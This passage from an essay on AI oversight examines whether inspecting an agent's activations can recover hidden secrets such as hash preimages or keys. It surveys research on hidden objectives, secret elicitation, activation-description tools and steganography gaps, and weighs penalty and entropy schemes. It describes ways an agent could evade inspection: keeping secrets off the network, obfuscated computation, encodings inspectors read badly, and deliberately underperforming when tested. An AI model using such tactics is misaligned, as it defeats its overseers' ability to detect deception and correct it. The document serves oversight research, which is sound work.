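An agent would more likely call a standard hashing program, which takes one step instead of 196. The message then appears in the call, unless the agent writes a script that picks a random x, hashes it and returns only the result. In that case x exists only in the memory of the computer that ran the script, so an inspector who recorded every activation in the network would still not have it. The overseer should therefore record that computer too, which ordinary software tools can do.

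This easy route depends on people being able to read the model's written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues count written reasoning as readable even if training has garbled it, because they want a measure developers can calculate before training. A model with low depth by their measure could therefore still reason in text that nobody understands.

### Words and goals that researchers have extracted

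Researchers have tested inspection on models with a secret planted in training, but not on models with a cryptographic key. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated judges that score AI systems during training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

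This result favours inspection, but how much the weights contributed is unclear, because the successful teams could also search the training data and only one team worked without access to the weights or the data.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared methods more directly. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret while refusing to reveal it:

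| Secret | How the model used it | What the auditor had to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | It gave hints about the word | The word, in one guess |
| An instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as text | It followed the instruction | The instruction, in five guesses |
| Whether the user was male or female | It gave advice that suited the user | One of two options |

The auditor was a smaller language model than the one with the secret. It received a question and the answer, and sometimes also the output of a method for extracting the secret. One such method was the *logit lens*, which takes activations from a middle layer and shows which words they would produce if the network stopped there. Another was a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations into a large set of features, few of them active at once, and attaches a description to each.

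On ordinary questions, both methods helped the auditor in most cases. The same information from a model without the secret generally didn't help, so the tools were detecting an effect of the secret on the model.

The researchers then asked for the secret directly. The most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, which doesn't involve looking inside the model. With this method, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the Base64 instruction and the user's gender. It was less effective for the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, but asking for the word in another language improved the results.

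The white-box methods still beat the baseline on direct questions, except with the secret word, where hardly any method worked. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret is often absent from the activations during a refusal. For the same reason, an inspector should record a signing agent's activations while it signs rather than while it answers questions about its key.

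The training data also affected the results. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the models with the word secret and the gender secret only on data related to each model's secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made the white-box methods unrealistically successful on the word. That advantage disappeared after the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

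### Translating activations into English

Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Their training includes tasks with known answers, such as predicting the words before or after the point where the activations were taken. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these oracles recovered secrets that researchers had trained into models.

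Such a tool can fail to report a secret that the activations represent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between what the activations represent and what an oracle can put into words.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that can be trained without known correct explanations. One model describes an activation in English, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original closely. In automated audits of a deliberately misaligned model, AI investigators with this tool did better than the baselines, and some succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

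The reward measures how well the second model rebuilds the activation, not whether the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that for three of Anthropic's Claude models, the descriptions preserve about 0.6 to 0.8 of the activation by the usual measure. In an experiment cited in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, descriptions of this type identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. A description can identify an activation without revealing what it represents.

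*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that these tools' descriptions sometimes include verifiably false claims about the model's input, and that further training doesn't make such errors less frequent. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tests the tools on known facts, such as the age group of a blog's author or the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

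The secrets in all these experiments were words, instructions, goals or facts about a person. Many of the tools work by finding a language model's words for such things, but the model has no word for a random 128-bit key. The activation that one layer passes on for one token consists of 8,192 16-bit numbers, or 131,072 bits, about a thousand times as many as the key. A description of the activation could leave out the key and still preserve nearly all of it.

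The inspector can, however, check a guessed key more directly than a guessed goal. In the experiments with the Base64 instruction, another language model had to judge whether the auditor's guess was close enough. With a key, the inspector could let a tool produce a million descriptions, most of them nonsense, and would need only one to contain the correct key.

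## Whether a recovered secret lets the overseer judge correctly

If one of the inspector's candidates hashes to the agent's output, B now has x. According to Premise 5, having x is enough to score y correctly. Whether that is true depends on what B wanted from y.

If B wanted y to equal O(111x), then knowing x lets B check that it does, but B hardly needs to look inside A for x, since an honest A will attach it to its output. The commenter on Arbital says the same of the Sudoku fragment, since A can attach the rest of its solution. Inspecting A helps only if A has a good reason to keep x private, for instance because x is a password still in use.

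If B wanted y *not* to have that form, x can only prove that A broke the rule. The same commenter puts the cat pictures in this class, because a short proof can show that a picture hides a message but not that it hides none. When A is honest, the inspector finds nothing, and B has to decide how strongly that suggests A is honest.

### What an empty search is worth

Suppose A outputs 1,000 strings, of which 100 are bad, and the inspector finds x for 90% of the bad ones. That exposes 90 strings and leaves 910, of which 10 are bad, so a search that finds nothing lowers the chance that a string is bad from 10% to about 1%. If the inspector finds x for only 10% of the bad strings, 90 of the remaining 990 are bad, and a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 9%. Finding x proves that a string is bad, no matter how often the inspector misses it in other bad strings.

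B also has to know the inspector's success rate. It could train copies of A to cheat and count how often the inspector catches them, but A may hide x in a way that the copies don't.

B can also try to show where y came from. If y came from a source of random bits, it is almost certainly good, and B no longer has to prove that no x exists. For a language model, part of y's origin is easy to trace. Suppose A writes y as 64 hexadecimal digits. Before each digit, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the log shows that all sixteen digits were equally likely at each of the 64 draws, then the software's random draws determined y, and the chance that y is bad is at most 1 in 2^128. If one digit had nearly all the probability each time, the network had already determined y before the draws,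 and B has to find out where the network got it.

This works because B would accept only one origin for the string, which isn't true of a plan to cure a disease.

### Paying the agent to explain itself

B could instead pay A to volunteer the arguments against its own output. Paul Christiano considered training A to produce an explanation along with y, and to maximise

B + λ · Info,

where B is the overseer's score, Info measures how much the explanation tells the overseer about the output, and λ is the weight on explaining.

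It is hard to find a λ that works. Suppose A can either write an original story or plagiarise one. B scores the original story at 6, and A can give 1 unit of information about it. B scores the plagiarised story at 10 if A keeps quiet and at 2 if A confesses, and the confession gives 5 units of information.

| What A does | Total reward | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original story and explains it | 6 + λ | 7 | 9 | 11 |
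| Plagiarises and keeps quiet | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plagiarises and confesses | 2 + 5λ | 7 | 17 | 27 |

If λ is small, A leaves out the damaging fact, and if it is large, A plagiarises in order to have something to confess. With these numbers, no value of λ makes writing an original story A's best option. With other numbers, there can be a range of λ that does, but B would have to know how much A has to hide in order to find it.

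The random strings are a worse case because an honest A has practically nothing to explain, while a cheat has 128 bits of x to reveal. Any λ large enough to get the cheat to reveal x also makes bad strings earn A the most reward. The commenter on Arbital raises the same objection, that an agent which picks both the action and the explanation will pick actions that give it a lot to explain. An inspector who can read x avoids the problem, because B gets the information without rewarding A for it.

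### Explanations that the overseer remembers

In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders tries to fix the objective by letting B learn from all earlier explanations. B uses what it has learned to score each output before reading that output's explanation, and it rewards only information it didn't already have.

With λ = 3, A gets 10 points for its first plagiarised story and 15 more for the confession. The next time, B recognises the trick, scores the story at 2 and learns nothing new from the confession, so original stories now earn A more points. A also gains nothing by saving its confession for later, because each output is a separate episode and training rewards A only for the current one.

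The scheme assumes that an explanation of one bad output helps B recognise others. Saunders says it fails for deceptive actions that A can't explain in a way that generalises. He also expects training to be difficult, because A gets a high reward for each type of explanation only once. A may also be able to carry out a deception some time before it can explain it, and B is fooled until then.

Revealing x exposes only one bad string, because the next has a new x. A more general confession, such as "I make these strings by hashing", wouldn't let B recognise the next one from its digits, but it could still help B inspect the agent's computation. Saunders suggests that B examine a trace of that computation for signs associated with the deceptive strategy, and a few confessed cases would give B labelled traces from which to learn those signs.

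### Large penalties for rare discoveries

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes making up for weak detection with a large penalty. B needs only some chance p of catching a forbidden output. When B catches one, it subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/p from A's reward, so any output A knows to be forbidden has a negative expected reward.

Suppose a bad string earns A 1 point and the inspector finds x half the time. A penalty of 3 points whenever the inspector finds x lowers A's average reward for a bad string to 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. An inspector who misses half of the secrets can still deter A from cheating, even though B will misjudge half of the bad strings it receives.

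In principle, B could do this without looking inside A. Saunders applies the scheme to Christiano's oracle model, with B guessing the hidden string at random. A guess at a 128-bit string has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, so the penalty has to exceed 2^128 points. Training by trial and error could not teach A to avoid this penalty, because the chance of one or more right guesses in a billion episodes is about 3 in 10^30. The scheme therefore assumes that A correctly models how B's rewards work, and so avoids a penalty it has never received.

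Access to the internals makes this assumption much less demanding. Saunders suggests checking randomly chosen locations in a trace of A's memory. If x is stored in one piece in a trillion-bit log, a million random checks per episode will find it in about one episode in a million. Over a billion episodes, an A that always cheated would be caught about a thousand times.

The other assumption is that B can specify a set of checks that always includes at least one that can expose the cheat. If A computes with obfuscated code and x never appears in a recognisable form, checking any location would fail to expose the cheat, so p is zero and no penalty is large enough to deter A.

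The penalty also has side effects when A isn't sure what counts as forbidden. In one of Saunders's examples, A has to write a critical essay without copying from a library it has no time to read in full. Many people have written about Shakespeare, so A might repeat one of them by accident. It may write about an obscure blog post instead, even if B would get more from an essay on Shakespeare. A also has a reason to prefer outputs whose faults, if any, are hard to detect, which favours ways of storing information that an inspector reads badly. A good estimate of p for each output would reduce these effects, but Saunders concedes that it isn't easy to get.

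### Rewarding variety

The forum post *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes a third repair, which suits the random strings especially well. B gives many outputs the same score, so A is free to choose the bad ones among them. The repair adds a reward for *entropy*, which measures how widely A spreads its choices, and this makes the best strategy unique. If the reward has weight c, and B has no other preference among outputs, A should produce each y with a probability proportional to e^(B(y)/c), so outputs with equal scores become equally likely.

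For 256-bit strings that B can't tell apart, this means A chooses uniformly among all 2^256, so it almost never picks a bad one. An A that hashes a random 128-bit x has at most 128 bits of entropy, compared with 256 for an honest A.

But B has to measure the entropy, and the obvious method fails. That method is to train a second model to estimate how likely A was to produce each string, and give A a larger bonus for unlikely ones. According to a reply to the post, apparently by Christiano, the second model can't distinguish O(111x) from a random string any more than B can, so it gives both the same estimate and A gets the same bonus for either.

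The post answers that A could produce its output one bit at a time, stating a probability for each bit and letting an outside process sample it. B can then calculate the entropy from the stated probabilities, much as it would from the logged probabilities of the 64 hexadecimal digits. This is harder when A has to plan ahead. A writer may settle on a plot before writing the first word, and the true probability of the text is then a sum over every plot that could have led to it.

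To cover such cases, the author proposes building A's outputs from reversible steps and penalizing A for any leftover data it needs to run them backwards. The author concedes that this method doesn't work for the one-way function example. To reverse a hash, A has to keep x, and it is penalized for those 128 bits even though y already determines them. The entropy estimate is then too low, even for an agent that hashes because B asked it to.

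Rewarding variety also assumes that bad outputs are rare among those that look good. Replies to *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* point out that a good plan may be tightly constrained, while a plan with a subtle bug in one step can vary freely in every other step. When B wants O(111x), good strings are rare, and a bonus for variety pushes A towards noise.

### Knowing what the agent knows

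For the hashes, B knew which secret it was missing, but in general it doesn't. Christiano's broader requirement is that the overseer know what the agent knows about how good its output is. He distinguishes this from fully understanding the agent, which would take far more work.

His example is linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data. Someone who fits house prices to floor areas may find that each extra square metre adds 2,000 pounds. They could not have guessed that number, and calculating it is much easier than designing a good model by hand. But once they have the line, it probably contains no knowledge they lack, even if they haven't followed every step of the arithmetic that produced it.

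B can't easily avoid this requirement by rejecting whatever it doesn't understand. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and B would lose much of what makes a capable agent useful by ruling them out. Every action also has consequences that nobody has traced, so understanding an action is a matter of degree.

Recovering a signing key can fall far short of this standard. Suppose the toy signer's message, 2790, stands for an order to pay a certain supplier, and the agent's signature on it is 65. The inspector recovers the private exponent, 413, so B now knows that the agent could have signed any message from 0 to 3232. But B had already read the order and checked the signature with the public key, and it still doesn't know the reason for the order. The agent may know that the supplier doesn't exist, and B can't learn that from the private exponent.

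Once B recovers the key, 413, B can no longer use the signature 65 to show a third party that the agent signed 2790, because anyone with the key can produce that signature.

To judge the order, the inspector would have to find out what the agent believed about the supplier when it signed. The inspector would have to search the same recording for that belief, with no easy test of the result like trying a key. ARC lists *mechanistic anomaly detection* as an optional part of its research plan, and describes it as a tool for determining whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons". Such a tool would address the question of what the agent believed, which recovering the key does not answer.

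### One key or many preimages

For encrypted messages, a recovered key is much more useful to B than a preimage, because B can use it to decrypt every later message under the same key and any earlier ones B has kept. A preimage explains only one output, so B has to start again for the next.

Suppose A produces 10,000 outputs, and recovering a secret takes 100 hours of work. If one key covers all the outputs, the total is 100 hours, or 36 seconds per output. If each output has its own x and the inspector has to start over every time, the total is a million hours. The difference should be smaller in practice, because much of the work is learning where A does its hashing and how it encodes numbers. If A always handles x in the same way, the inspector does that part once, and then only has to read off and test the candidates for each output.

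If A uses a fresh x for each output, B could inspect only a random sample and rely on penalties to deter cheating on the rest. If it inspects 1% of outputs and finds x in 90% of the bad ones it inspects, p is 0.009, and the penalty has to be more than 111 times what A gains by cheating.

The distinction between permanent and fresh secrets is not always clear. If an agent changes its keys often and deletes the old ones, each recovered key decrypts only a few messages. In ECDSA, however, an overseer who recovers the one-time number used for a single signature can calculate the permanent private key.

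### Measuring hidden content by what a reader gains

An overseer can sometimes learn that an output has hidden content without recovering any secret, by watching what somebody else does with it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, base a measure on this. They compare a *receiver*, who may know how to decode a text, with a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability who doesn't. Both attempt a task chosen by the overseer, with and without the text. If I_rec and I_sen are the improvements that the text brings to each, the *steganographic gap* is

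Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

and dividing it by I_rec gives the share of the text's usefulness that only the receiver can get at.

Older methods of detecting steganography compare a suspicious text with innocent ones. They can't detect a scheme whose outputs have exactly the same statistics as innocent text, and nobody has a reliable sample of innocent text for a language model's reasoning. Measuring the gap doesn't require such a sample. B could notice that another agent performs better after seeing one of two cat pictures, even if B can't tell the pictures apart.

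In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin through a series of flips. One model learned to write "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another used four code words, adding "East" for heads and "West" for tails. Reading its own reasoning improved the four-word model's accuracy by 52 percentage points. The two-word model gained 37 points from the same text, a gap of 15 points, or 29% of the four-word model's gain. For a model that had learned no code words, the gap was 92%.

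The number of unknown words doesn't determine the gap. The model without code words was also missing two words when it read the two-word model's text, yet that gap was 70%. A sentinel that already has part of a code can apparently work out much of the rest. With more time to think, sentinels also did better and worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" meant more often.

B could test premise 5 by giving the sentinel a recovered key and measuring the gap again. If the gap disappears, the key accounts for the receiver's whole advantage on that task. If some of the gap remains, either the text contains something else that the receiver can use, or the sentinel is worse at the task.

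The comparison requires B to intercept the text, show it to both models, observe their responses without real-world harm, and see the effect within the test. Running a receiver on stored reasoning meets these conditions, but the test would miss the effect if the receiver waits a year before acting. A receiver that suspects a test can also underperform on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in ordinary tests, because the receiver would have to match a sentinel whose ability it may not know. Their experiments used codes that they had built or trained in, since current models have only a weak ability to communicate in hidden codes.

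A text can be harmful even when the gap is zero. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone if the applicant was English and a positive tone if the applicant was Welsh. The untrained version of the model predicted the loan decisions from these summaries just as accurately, about 88% of the time, so there was no positive gap. The summaries were still biased, in a form any capable reader could use.

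The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues scrambled the words in some reasoning about mathematics problems but left the numerals alone. The sentinel could still get the answers, and the gap on that task stayed near zero. The gap rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the writer had mentioned being tested. Anwar and colleagues also prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them but produces one on some other task. Adding tasks to the list can shrink the set of messages that escape detection but cannot empty it.

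They prove a second result about messages that only become useful later. Suppose the receiver needs a yes-or-no answer, written as 1 or 0. The sender compares the answer with another bit, W, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and records 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. The sender then encrypts the result so that only the receiver can decrypt it. If the test leaves W out, the decrypted bit gives even the receiver no information about the answer, and the gap is zero. Once the receiver learns W, it can recover the answer.

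An overseer who recovered the key would be in the same position as the receiver during the test. The overseer could decrypt the message correctly and still not know the answer, because W might appear only after deployment, for example as a web page the agent later reads.
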